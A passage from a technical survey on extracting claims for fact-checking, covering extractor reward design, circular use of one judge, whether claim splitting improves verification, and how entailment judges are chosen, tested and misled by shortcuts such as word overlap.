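*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* first trains Llama 3.1 8B on claim sets written by the larger Llama 3.1 405B, then uses reinforcement learning. The reward is the sum of three scores, each between 0 and 1, based on correct formatting, a checklist and the verdicts of a fact-checking model.

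A language model applies the checklist to each claim. A claim gets nothing unless it is a complete sentence with a single verifiable proposition, which should rule out copies like set D. Otherwise it can earn these amounts:

- 0.40 if a reader could find the right evidence from the claim alone
- 0.30 if it names people, things and events explicitly
- 0.15 if it keeps any qualifiers it needs, such as a time or a condition
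- 0.15 if it adds nothing that the question, context and sentence don't support

The checklist reward is the geometric mean of the claims' scores. An invented claim that is clear and easy to look up still scores 0.85, and no checklist item concerns coverage or repetition.

The fact-checker's verdicts put some pressure on coverage. The fact-checker gives each claim a probability of being true, and *p̄* is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the label *ℓ* is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, the reward is

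$$r = 1 - (\bar{p} - \ell)^2$$

If the library really closed to save money, the library sentence is false but all of set A's claims are true, so *p̄* is near 1 and the reward is near 0. Set B includes the false reason and gets nearly the full reward. But when the source sentence is true, an extractor loses nothing by leaving facts out and can get nearly the full reward with one vague true claim.

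The geometric mean also discourages splitting. Suppose a false sentence yields one false claim, which has a probability of 0.01, and the other claims each have a probability of 0.99. The reward is 0.99 with two claims in total, 0.84 with five, and 0.61 with ten, because the true claims dilute the error.

This may partly explain the results in the next table. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts. The PerplexityAI sentences are biographical, like the training data, while FELM consists of ChatGPT's answers to questions about world knowledge.

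| Training | PerplexityAI, macro-F1 | Claims per sentence | FELM, macro-F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 67.46 | 2.00 | 68.57 | 5.05 |
| Fact-checker reward only | 72.71 | 1.49 | 64.94 | 3.40 |
| Learning from the larger model only | 71.55 | 2.28 | 66.39 | 5.01 |
| All of these with the checklist | 73.15 | 2.36 | 67.23 | 5.22 |

The second and fourth rows also include the formatting reward. When the model is trained with the fact-checker's reward but without the checklist's, it splits less, does better on biographies and does worse on other topics. Adding the checklist helps restore the splitting. Most of the improvement on biographies comes from copying the larger model's behavior, and reinforcement learning adds 1.6 points. On FELM, even the full method does worse than the untrained model with the same prompt.

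In the paper's blind human evaluation, the trained model got high ratings on all five criteria and beat the prompted 405B model on most of them. Its completeness was only comparable to that of other extractors, as might be expected since the reward had no direct term for coverage. FActScore's prompt matched it on completeness, but almost all of that prompt's claim sets contained repetition. The three annotators agreed strongly on repetition (a kappa of 0.9, where 1 is perfect) but only moderately on completeness (0.5), so small differences in the completeness ratings aren't reliable.

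### Using one judge to select the data and score the results

A judge's mistakes can go unnoticed if the same judge helps train an extractor and then scores it. Hosseini and colleagues used one T5 model for both. The model filtered ROSE, which reduced the training set from 2,089 passages to 1,923 and the development set from 411 to 383, and then scored the extractors on that development set.

Suppose the judge tends to accept claims that turn "some critics" into "critics". Training examples with this distortion stay in the data, the extractor learns to produce it, and the judge marks the result as faithful. If the judge instead rejects a good way of wording claims, those examples disappear from the training data, and an extractor that words claims that way also loses points.

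The gold claims in the filtered data have a faithfulness of 99.71%, which Hosseini and colleagues take as a sign of the data's quality. But this figure was almost certain to be high, because every remaining claim had already scored at least 0.9 with the same judge. The coverage of 96.54% is more informative because the filter was much less strict about omissions.

Huang's experiment is even more circular. The same judge supplies the reward and scores the trained model. Qwen3 32B wrote the judge's training claims, part of the extractor's training data, and part of the benchmark. It is also one of the models evaluated, and has the highest completeness.

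The simplest safeguard is to score the final results with a judge from another model family, or with people. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* did something similar by training with one fact-checker, MiniCheck, and then replacing it with another, ClearCheck. The trained extractor still beat the untrained one on macro-F1 in five of six tests, but the size of its advantage changed a lot. On single sentences from PerplexityAI it shrank from 5.7 points to 0.5, and on single sentences from ChatGPT it grew from 2.0 to 14.5.

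### Whether better claims make fact-checking more accurate

A higher faithfulness or coverage score is useful to a fact-checking system only if it leads to better verdicts. Early results were discouraging even for the basic step of splitting sentences into claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking a whole sentence with checking its claims separately and accepting the sentence only if every claim passed. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed results for smaller specialized checkers, and raised the cost two to four times. The paper advised against splitting until it brought a clear benefit.

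Hu, Long and Wang studied the conflicting evidence on whether splitting claims helps fact-checking in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024). *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their finding that splitting helps weak fact-checkers more than strong ones because it gives them simpler claims to check.

Huang tested the largest trained extractor with seven fact-checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of texts to check against documents. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts.

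| Fact-checker | No splitting | GPT-4's claims | Huang's extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | 58.8% | 55.5% |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | 60.9% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.6% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.7% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Huang's extractor ranks last with every fact-checker, despite its 98.96% correctness and 93.70% completeness. The best result, 74.7%, comes from not splitting. SummaC-Conv, the weakest fact-checker in the table, loses the most from splitting, which doesn't fit the idea that weak fact-checkers benefit most.

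Huang blames the rule that every claim must pass. If a fact-checker accepts 95% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a true sentence split into three claims only 86% of the time. This could explain why splitting lowers accuracy, but the same rule applied to GPT-4's claims, which did better, so some of the difference must come from the claims themselves.

The best amount of splitting also depends on the fact-checker. Lu and colleagues measured a fact-checker's confidence as the gap between its probabilities for "true" and "false". They found that Llama 3 8B with evidence retrieval was most confident about claims with one fact, while a fine-tuned T5 model was most confident about claims with four. They trained a small model to decide whether to split each claim further, using the increase in the fact-checker's confidence as the reward.

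On sentences from PerplexityAI with two or four facts, this dynamic decomposition raised accuracy by 12 points on average. On ChatGPT's sentences with four facts, it had the highest confidence of the five methods compared and the lowest accuracy. This held for all three ways the fact-checker reached its verdict. With retrieval, for example, its accuracy was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the other methods. These figures are losses, although the paper describes the accuracy gains on ChatGPT's sentences as negligible. Confidence was therefore a poor substitute for accuracy here, even though the figures may exaggerate the harm. Several of the other methods' scores without retrieval are exactly 83.5%, probably because the fact-checker rejected everything and 83.5% of the sentences were false.

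More recent extractors do better. The trained model in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* had an average macro-F1 of 71.75 over six tests, compared with 69.76 for VeriScore's prompt, 65.91 for dynamic decomposition and 65.51 for FActScore's prompt. It also returned about a third as many claims as FActScore's prompt, which reduces the work of checking them. The comparison shows that some extractors are better than others, but it doesn't show whether extraction is worthwhile, because it doesn't include checking whole texts without extracting claims.

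Roy Dipta and colleagues do compare their method with fact-checkers that don't split claims. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on about 5,000 claims, outperformed fact-checkers of similar size, both with and without splitting, across 11 benchmarks. But the model writes the questions, answers them and gives the verdict, and training improves all three steps together, so the result can't show how much of the gain came from better splitting.

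Good claims are of limited use if the fact-checker gets the wrong evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and people marked the passages in news articles that bore on each one. Splitting improved the verdicts significantly when each claim came with its own passages. When every claim came with the evidence for the whole rumor, splitting did not improve the verdicts and often made them worse, both on the rumors and on two other datasets. The extraction method was the same throughout, so extraction quality can't account for the difference.

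Splitting a claim can also help find evidence. In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), searches based on the parts of a claim led to better verdicts than searches based on the whole claim, with relative gains of up to 20%. Verdicts improved less than retrieval, probably because the fact-checkers had trouble with ranges, thresholds and other numerical details.

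In *VetScore*, hand corrections barely changed the scores, which suggests that there is little to gain from improving a good extractor, at least on veterinary answers. But the experiment didn't measure whether the corrections made the scores more accurate.

Most of these tests also give no credit for finding the error. In the case where the library closed to save money, sets B, C and D all lead a perfect fact-checker to reject the sentence, so all three would count as equally successful. A test that also required identifying the false part of the sentence would give credit only to set B.

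## Choosing and testing the entailment model

Changing the model that judges support can reverse a ranking of systems. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) scored six systems that write reasons for recommending a product. They measured how well a reference explanation supported each system's statements, once with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and once with an NLI classifier. For mobile phones, the XRec system ranked first with the language model (32%) and last with the classifier (10%), while the NRT system ranked last with the language model (11%) and first with the classifier (25%).

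The rankings differ partly because the language model was given the whole reference explanation, while the classifier compared single statements in pairs. Nobody can tell which ranking is right without human verdicts on the same statements. An evaluator therefore needs to test a judge on the kind of claims it will score.

### How judges reach a verdict

An NLI classifier reads the premise and hypothesis together and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral. The evaluator normally uses only the entailment probability. Most of these classifiers were trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of labeled sentence pairs. Some were also trained on ANLI, which contains examples people wrote that earlier models got wrong.

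*MiniCheck* argues that such data are too simple for checking generated text, where one claim can contain several facts and the support for each can be spread over several sentences. Some models are therefore trained to check claims against documents. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes one of them, AlignScore, a RoBERTa model trained on seven tasks, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase, all converted to pairs of texts. AlignScore splits the premise into chunks of about 350 tokens and the hypothesis into sentences, then scores every sentence against every chunk. The final score is the average of each sentence's best score.

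Splitting the premise into chunks lets AlignScore handle a premise of any length, but it can't combine evidence from different chunks. For example, if one chunk ends with the sentence that names the Harrow Street library and the next begins with "It opened in 1998", neither chunk entails "The Harrow Street library opened in 1998". A premise short enough to fit into one chunk avoids this problem.

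*MiniCheck* trains a model to combine evidence, using synthetic data. GPT-4 takes a fact and writes two sentences that support it only together. For example, "The Harrow Street library closed in 2009" could become "The library celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2008" and "It closed the following year." GPT-4 then writes one document that includes both sentences and another that leaves one out. The same claim is supported by the first document and unsupported by the second, so the model can't learn the answer from the claim's wording. This training should also suit the coverage check, because its premise consists of several claims. *MiniCheck* merges contradiction and neutral into one label, "unsupported", and normally accepts a claim if its score is above 0.5.

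A prompted language model gets the texts with written instructions and returns a verdict. The instructions can settle borderline cases, such as whether strongly implied information counts, but the model usually gives no probability. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that its provider doesn't release the probabilities of the words it generates. They chose not to ask the model how confident it was, because a stated confidence is a different quantity from those probabilities. Without a probability, users have no threshold to adjust, so they have to rewrite the prompt to make the judge stricter.

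In 2026 several companies released decision models, which combine features of both. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of answers, such as "supported" and "not supported", and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text.

### Input length, cost and repeatability

| Judge | How much text it can use | Output | Cost | Same verdict on a second run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
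| NLI classifier | Often 512 tokens | Three probabilities | Low | Yes, with the same model file and settings |
| AlignScore or MiniCheck | Long texts, in chunks if necessary | A score for support | Low | Yes, with the same model file and settings |
| Prompted language model | A whole answer with its context | Usually a label | High | Not always |
| Decision model | A claim with a full document | A probability for each answer | Low | Only if the provider keeps the version available |

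The 512-token limit matters mostly for faithfulness, since the joint premise for coverage contains only the claims from one sentence and is short. A language model handles context better, which is the main reason to use one.

Do Rosario and Atef put the cost of checking 1,000 claims at $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and about $0.05 with Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe. At those prices, the 70,000 claims that Metropolitansky and Larson judged would cost about $630 with GPT-6 Astra and $3.40 with Jev. The difference grows for measures that compare claims in pairs, such as semantic entropy, because comparing ten claims with each other in both directions takes 90 checks. Kabongo and Guigue consider language models too expensive for pairwise checks at scale.

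The cost gap between GPT-4 and small models dates back to at least 2024, when checking the whole LLM-AggreFact benchmark cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model, according to the benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

Some language models can give different verdicts from run to run. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and *SLMJury* (2026) notes that those that always reason need some randomness in choosing words to produce a valid answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) asks Gemini 2.5 Flash for three verdicts and takes the majority when the answer is a label. If each verdict had an independent 90% chance of being right, the majority would be right 97% of the time. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so voting removes only the random ones.

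Providers can also change or withdraw a hosted model. An evaluator should record the exact version and keep the individual verdicts, so that others can at least recalculate the score.

For judges that give probabilities, the usual threshold of 0.5 is only a convention. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers report that adjusting it for each dataset improves results slightly. The adjustment needs labeled claims that play no part in the final test. When Do Rosario and Atef chose a threshold on the same claims they used to measure accuracy, the result was 75.82%. Choosing it on separate claims gave 74.10%. (Their threshold decided which claims to pass from Jev to GPT-6 Astra, but the problem is the same.)

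Choosing a prompt carries the same risk. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether language models' answers are accurate, selected its judges and their prompts by comparing them on 320 private examples.

### How current judges perform on benchmarks

Sensitivity is the share of entailed cases that a judge labels entailed, and specificity is the share of non-entailed cases that it labels not entailed. LLM-AggreFact averages the two rates for each of its 11 datasets, then averages the results across datasets, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50%.

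In November 2026 the six best published systems on its leaderboard scored between 77.8% and 79.5%, as Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report. MiniCheck-FT5, from 2024, scored about 75%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system combines three models and scored 79.51%, with a 95% interval from 78.47% to 80.53%. That interval includes five of the other six scores, so the order at the top means little. (Their company sells the system.)

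The kinds of mistake differ much more than the averages do. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with its three component models on 2,992 claims:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

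The decision models accept about a third of the unsupported claims. The language model accepts a fifth of them, but also rejects a fifth of the supported claims.

Do Rosario and Atef found a similar difference on 495 claims. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, a difference well within chance, but GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims and Jev accepted 46. Giving GPT-6 Astra more reasoning effort hardly changed its average. The sample is too small to rank the two models by average. One of its datasets has only four unsupported claims, so a single verdict there can move the overall average by more than a point.

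These rates don't carry over directly to claim extraction. If a judge wrongly rejected a fifth of all faithful claims, no extractor could score much above 80% for faithfulness, yet GPT-4o accepted 99% of Claimify's claims. Extracted claims usually stay close to the wording of their source, which makes the faithful ones easier to recognize. The premise is also shorter, and decision model A did better on shorter documents, averaging 80.2% on those under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets also differs between those groups.

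One of the 11 datasets is relevant to coverage because its hypotheses are multi-sentence summaries that are mostly right. Decision model A, which read each summary as a whole, found only 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. The combined system found 33, including several that it caught by checking the summary one sentence at a time. A coverage check that uses a whole answer as the hypothesis risks the same mistake, since one missing detail is easy to overlook in a long text.

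Language models do better on other benchmarks. *DocScope* (2026), which tests understanding of long documents, compared several models' judgments of factual consistency with people's. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.61 on a similar scale. Some of the remaining disagreement between models and people must therefore come from cases that people find debatable.

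Using a cheap judge for most claims and an expensive one for the rest can save money. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the two decision models both accepted 5,911 claims with high confidence, and 98.7% of those claims were supported. Do Rosario and Atef sent the claims on which Jev had low confidence to GPT-6 Astra, which cut the cost to $2.92 per 1,000 claims with no measurable loss in average accuracy. But sending it the same share of claims chosen at random worked equally well, and the combination still accepted 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra alone.

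### How judges perform on extracted claims

Metropolitansky and Larson tested their judges on the claims they wanted to score. They drew 20 claims at random from each of four extractors and labeled all 80 without looking at the language model's verdicts.

| Judge | Premise | Conflicts with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | Source sentence | 32 of 80 |
| NLI classifier | Question, context and source sentence | 12 of 80 |
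| GPT-4o with a written prompt | Question, context and source sentence | 5 of 80 |

Changing only the premise removed 20 of the classifier's conflicts. GPT-4o did better still, although with 80 claims its true conflict rate could be from about 3% to 14%. It made five mistakes, rejecting two faithful claims that drew on several parts of the context and accepting three distorted claims.

Those three mistakes matter more than the total suggests. In the full study, GPT-4o rejected about 4% of claims, averaged over the four extractors. At that rate, it would have rejected about three of the 80. If two of those rejections were wrong, it found about one distortion and missed three. A judge that accepted every claim would have had about four conflicts, fewer than GPT-4o. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a random sample of mostly faithful claims is a poor test of specificity.

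Huang used a balanced test instead, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported examples. Huang ran four existing NLI classifiers, and a judge he or she had trained for the task, on this test and two standard NLI tests. Precision here is the share of accepted examples that are truly supported, and recall is the same as sensitivity. The specificity column is derived from precision, recall and the equal split between supported and unsupported examples.

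| Judge | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy, Huang's test | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bart-large-mnli | 82.93% | 99.48% | 79.5% | 89.50% | 79.71% | 81.40% |
| nli-deberta-v3-large | 84.91% | 97.23% | 82.7% | 89.97% | 94.94% | 93.98% |
| nli-roberta-base | 97.21% | 90.32% | 97.4% | 93.86% | 94.62% | 92.39% |
| nli-MiniLM2-L6-H768 | 97.68% | 90.84% | 97.8% | 94.34% | 94.57% | 92.17% |
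| Huang's judge | 99.65% | 98.62% | 99.7% | 99.14% | 83.34% | 71.95% |

The judge bart-large-mnli accepts nearly all supported examples, but also a fifth of the unsupported ones. The judge nli-roberta-base accepts almost none of the unsupported examples, but it rejects a tenth of the supported ones. The same set of extracted claims would therefore score higher with bart-large-mnli than with nli-roberta-base.

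A good result on standard NLI data didn't guarantee a good result on claims. The DeBERTa model has the best accuracy on both SNLI and MultiNLI, but two smaller classifiers beat it on Huang's test. The low score of bart-large-mnli on MultiNLI is odd because the model was trained on that dataset. One possible cause is a mistake in converting its three labels into two, for example by counting some neutral pairs as supported. Anyone using a ready-made classifier should check which output stands for entailment and what happens to the neutral label.

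Huang's own judge scored 99.14% on examples made in the same way as its training data. Qwen3 32B split summaries of Wikipedia articles into trees of smaller and smaller claims. For faithfulness, the unsupported examples pair a claim with one from a different part of the tree. Such a mismatch is much easier to reject than a claim with one wrong date.

The judge's accuracy falls to 71.95% on MultiNLI. Always answering "unsupported" would score about 65% there, based on the share of supported examples implied by Huang's figures. The SNLI and MultiNLI results make it risky to use the judge on another extractor's claims without first testing it on them. The judge wasn't built for either dataset's task, though, so it may still judge claims from Qwen3 well.

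### Why agreement with people can look low

On 40 claim sets from Amazon reviews, the T5 judge that Hosseini and colleagues used agreed with annotators on 98.5% of the claims, yet the correlation for faithfulness was only 0.476 because the scores hardly varied. An invented breakdown of 263 claims, the number in that study, shows the effect:

| | People reject | Judge rejects | Both reject | Agreement | Correlation |
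|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few distortions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 98.5% | 0.49 |
| Many distortions | 132 | 132 | 130 | 98.5% | 0.97 |

The judge makes four mistakes in each row, two in each direction. In the row with few distortions, four mistakes are many relative to the number of distortions to detect, and the judge's specificity is only 50% despite 98.5% agreement. A test set therefore needs plenty of bad claims, even if the extractor rarely produces them.

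In the real study, coverage varied more than faithfulness, which probably explains its higher correlation of 0.647. Only one person labeled each example, so the study can't show how often people would have disagreed.

A study of a different task, summarizing clinical trials, gives a stronger reason for caution. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, scored summaries with a small DeBERTa classifier, using the trial record as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness. The classifier's average entailment probability had a correlation of 0.304 with the overall human rating and −0.058 with the rating for unsupported claims, the most common fault.

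Williams argues that this happens because a plausible invention doesn't contradict the record, so NLI can't detect it. But NLI should label such an invention neutral if the record doesn't support it either, and a good judge would then reject it. The classifier is a likelier cause. Its average entailment probability was between 0.16 and 0.25 for the three language models that wrote the summaries, so it apparently rejected most sentences, good and bad. Summary sentences also condense and reword the record more than extracted claims do, and with only 51 ratings, all by one person, chance could have strongly affected the result.

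Williams also used the classifier to test whether giving the language models related research abstracts made their summaries more faithful. The average entailment probability rose by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001). With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a tiny change can be statistically significant. The score was unrelated to human ratings of unsupported claims, so this result doesn't show that the summaries contained fewer of them.

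### Deleting, altering and paraphrasing claims

An evaluator can test a judge without a benchmark by starting from a good claim set and changing it in ways that have a known effect. Set B contains the claims "The Harrow Street library opened in 1998" and "The Harrow Street library closed in 2009 because its roof leaked." A perfect judge would give these scores:

| Change to set B | Faithfulness | Coverage, one verdict | Coverage by element |
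|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the claim about the opening | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Change 1998 to 1989 | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Change "because its roof leaked" to "and its roof leaked" | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Paraphrase both claims | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paraphrases could be "The Harrow Street library opened its doors in 1998" and "A leaking roof led to the closure of the Harrow Street library in 2009."

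Deleting a claim should lower only coverage. Replacing "because" should also lower only coverage, and it tests separately for lost links. Altering a date should lower both coverage and faithfulness, because the altered claim is unfaithful and the correct date is now missing. Altering a name should also lower both, provided the coverage check's hypothesis uses the library's name instead of "it". If a paraphrase lowers either score, the judge is sensitive to wording and will penalize extractors that rephrase.

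To run the test on real data:

1. Have a person pick about 100 source sentences whose claim sets are faithful and complete.
2. Score the unchanged sets. A set that already fails counts as a wrong rejection, and the evaluator leaves it out of the remaining steps.
3. Make one change at a time and score the set again.
4. For each kind of change, report how often each score moved as it should.

The results for unchanged and paraphrased sets estimate the judge's sensitivity, and those for damaged sets estimate its specificity. Faithfulness and coverage need separate figures, because a judge that is good at one check may be poor at the other. If the judge rejects 90 of 100 altered claims, its true rejection rate is probably between 83% and 94%.

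A deletion is a valid test only if it removes information. If the extracted claims are redundant, the remaining claims may entail the deleted one, and coverage should then stay the same. *MiniCheck* addressed the same problem when removing sentences from documents by using GPT-4 to confirm that the remaining information no longer supported the fact. A person can check 100 claim sets this way in an afternoon.

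Alterations should be plausible. Changing 1998 to 1989 is a better test than changing it to 1702, which a judge could reject because the date is absurd. Even plausible alterations are probably easier to detect than the distortions extractors produce, such as the claim that added NASA to a sentence about the Curiosity rover. The evaluator should therefore include in the test any real distortions found in earlier checks, and treat the result for altered dates and names as the best the judge is likely to do.

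## Systematic mistakes of entailment models and the score each one distorts

Many of the mistakes entailment models make are systematic. The models tend to fail on the same kinds of text, and each kind of failure pushes faithfulness or coverage in a particular direction, unlike random mistakes, which partly cancel out over a large set of claims.

### Word overlap taken for entailment

The best-documented mistake is accepting a hypothesis because its words also occur in the premise. If the premise is both sentences about the Harrow Street library, a judge that makes this mistake will accept "The Harrow Street library opened in 2009" because every word of it is in the text.

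McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to detect this. It has 30,000 pairs made from templates, half of them entailed, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They tested for three versions of the shortcut, shown here with invented examples. The last two columns count the MultiNLI training pairs for which each shortcut gives the right or the wrong answer. Each row includes the rows below it.

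| Shortcut | Accepts a hypothesis if | Mistake it causes | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all its words are in the premise | "The council was sued by the library" entails "The council sued the library" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | its words form an unbroken run in the premise | "The library near the school closed" entails "The school closed" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the roof leaked, the library closed" entails "The roof leaked" | 1,004 | 58 |

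McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a 2018 language model that many NLI classifiers build on. The models got nearly all the entailed pairs right but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT reached 39% on one type of lexical overlap but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

The training data explain much of this. Lexical overlap gives the right answer for 89% of the MultiNLI pairs it applies to, and about half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise, which a model can learn as a special case. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But when they left out some types of pair, BERT got 0% on entailed passives, probably because the passives it was trained on were mostly not entailed. Training a judge on one kind of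 distortion can therefore make it reject faithful claims that resemble that distortion.

Fine-tuned classifiers still have the problem. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but only 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS. A training method that gives less weight to examples a shortcut can solve raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. It lowered the MultiNLI score by less than a point.

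Large language models do better. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without examples or reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scores 65.5% on HANS, Gemma 3 27B scores 73.7% and Qwen3 235B scores 76.2%. A model that accepted every pair would score 50%. If Qwen3 accepted nearly all the entailed pairs, as the older models did, it also accepted almost half of the non-entailed pairs.

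They also gave GPT-5.1 3,000 MultiNLI pairs whose two texts were very similar, split equally among the three labels. It answered "entailment" for 40.7% of them instead of 33.3%, so it accepted at least 11% of the non-entailed pairs. On 3,000 pairs with low similarity, it answered "entailment" for only 24.7%, so it rejected at least a quarter of the entailed ones. Both estimates assume the dataset's labels are correct, though some are debatable. The bias has therefore shrunk since 2019 but persists, and low similarity also biases the model against paraphrases.

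Word overlap between the claims and the source raises both the faithfulness and coverage scores. A claim with a swapped date can pass the faithfulness check, and set A can get full coverage because its three claims contain every word of the source sentence except "it", "and" and "because". An extractor that rephrases a lot scores lower on both because its claims share fewer words with the source.

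### Why extracted claims are a hard case

An extractor usually reuses the words of its source, so a faithful claim and a distorted one can look almost the same. The distorted claim "The Harrow Street library closed in 1998" differs from a faithful one only in its date, which also appears in the source.

Standard NLI data rarely contain non-entailed hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI have this complete overlap, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of hypotheses with complete overlap are entailed. A classifier can learn from SNLI that shared words mean entailment because very few training examples contradict that rule.

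A random sample of extracted claims rarely exposes the shortcut either, because most of the claims are faithful.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in embedding models. Even those trained to measure similarity of meaning do poorly at detecting a small change to an attribute or a relation when most of the words stay the same, and this also affects automatic scoring of summaries. This is another reason not to use embeddings to detect distortions.

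### The cost of penalizing shared words

One response is to subtract credit for overlap. *From Articles to Premises* does this for PrimeFacts, its collection of sentences from fact-checking articles that language models rewrote to stand alone. For a set *D* of rewrites *p* and source sentences *s*, the score is

$$\text{DFS}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,s)\in D} E(p,s)\,\big(1 - O(p,s)\big), \qquad O(p,s) = \frac{|t(p)\cap t(s)|}{|t(p)|}$$

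where *E* is the judge's probability that the rewrite entails the source, *t* gives the words of a text, and *O* is the share of the rewrite's words that also occur in the source.

Treated as a rewrite of the library sentence, set D scores only 0.27 even with a perfect judge, because 11 of its 15 words match words in the source. If the source had already named the library and the rewrite left the sentence unchanged, the score would be 0. The paper acknowledges that the measure underrates sentences that were already self-contained.

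Inventing something helps. Adding "a former chapel" to set D leaves the entailment intact, and the three extra words raise its score to 0.39.

The penalty strongly affects the ranking in the published results. Qwen3 14B had the highest average entailment of the six models (0.91) but the lowest DFS (0.03), while Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest entailment (0.67) but the highest DFS (0.21). A low DFS is not a sign of unfaithful rewriting, since Qwen3 235B scored only 0.19 even though annotators found no factual inconsistencies in the 100 rewrites they read.

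The same penalty would do more harm in an ordinary faithfulness check. With both library sentences as premise, "The Harrow Street library closed in 2009" would score 0 because it uses only words from the premise. The false claim that the library was demolished in 2009 adds two new words, so it would score 0.05 even if the judge's entailment probability were only 20%. A safer approach is to leave the score alone and use overlap to choose which accepted claims a person should reread.

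### Verdicts guessed from the hypothesis

A judge can also reach a verdict from the wording of the hypothesis alone. For SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many used the same shortcuts, which left wording patterns associated with each label.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. They split the test data into easy pairs, which this classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones.

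The traces they found point to different verdicts:

- Short hypotheses and vague words such as "some" and "various" go with entailment.
- Long hypotheses, descriptive adjectives and "because" go with neutral.
- "No", "never" and "nothing" go with contradiction.

In the library example, a judge that relies on these cues might accept the invented claim "The Harrow Street library held various events", which would raise faithfulness. The same cues can lower coverage, where the hypothesis is the whole source sentence. That sentence is fairly long and contains "because", so the judge may call it neutral and fail set B. Coverage would then be unfairly low for the sentences whose links most need checking.

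Tests of later classifiers give conflicting results on how much they rely on such cues. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI, and BERT and two similar models fell to about the level of always choosing one label. This drop may not mean that the models ignore the cues, because a missing premise is unlike anything in their training. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) instead gave RoBERTa uninformative premises, and the model's accuracy was 23.3 points higher on the easy hypotheses than on the hard ones, where it did worse than chance. This test is closer to real use, because a judge always has a premise.

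Replacing crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the traces. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), classifiers trained only on hypotheses written by one language model did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models leave similar traces. MiniCheck's paired documents avoid some of these traces.

An evaluator can check for this problem by running the judge on real claims about the library with an unrelated premise, such as a paragraph about a bridge. If a claim still passes, it must have passed for some reason other than support from the premise.

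### Outside knowledge

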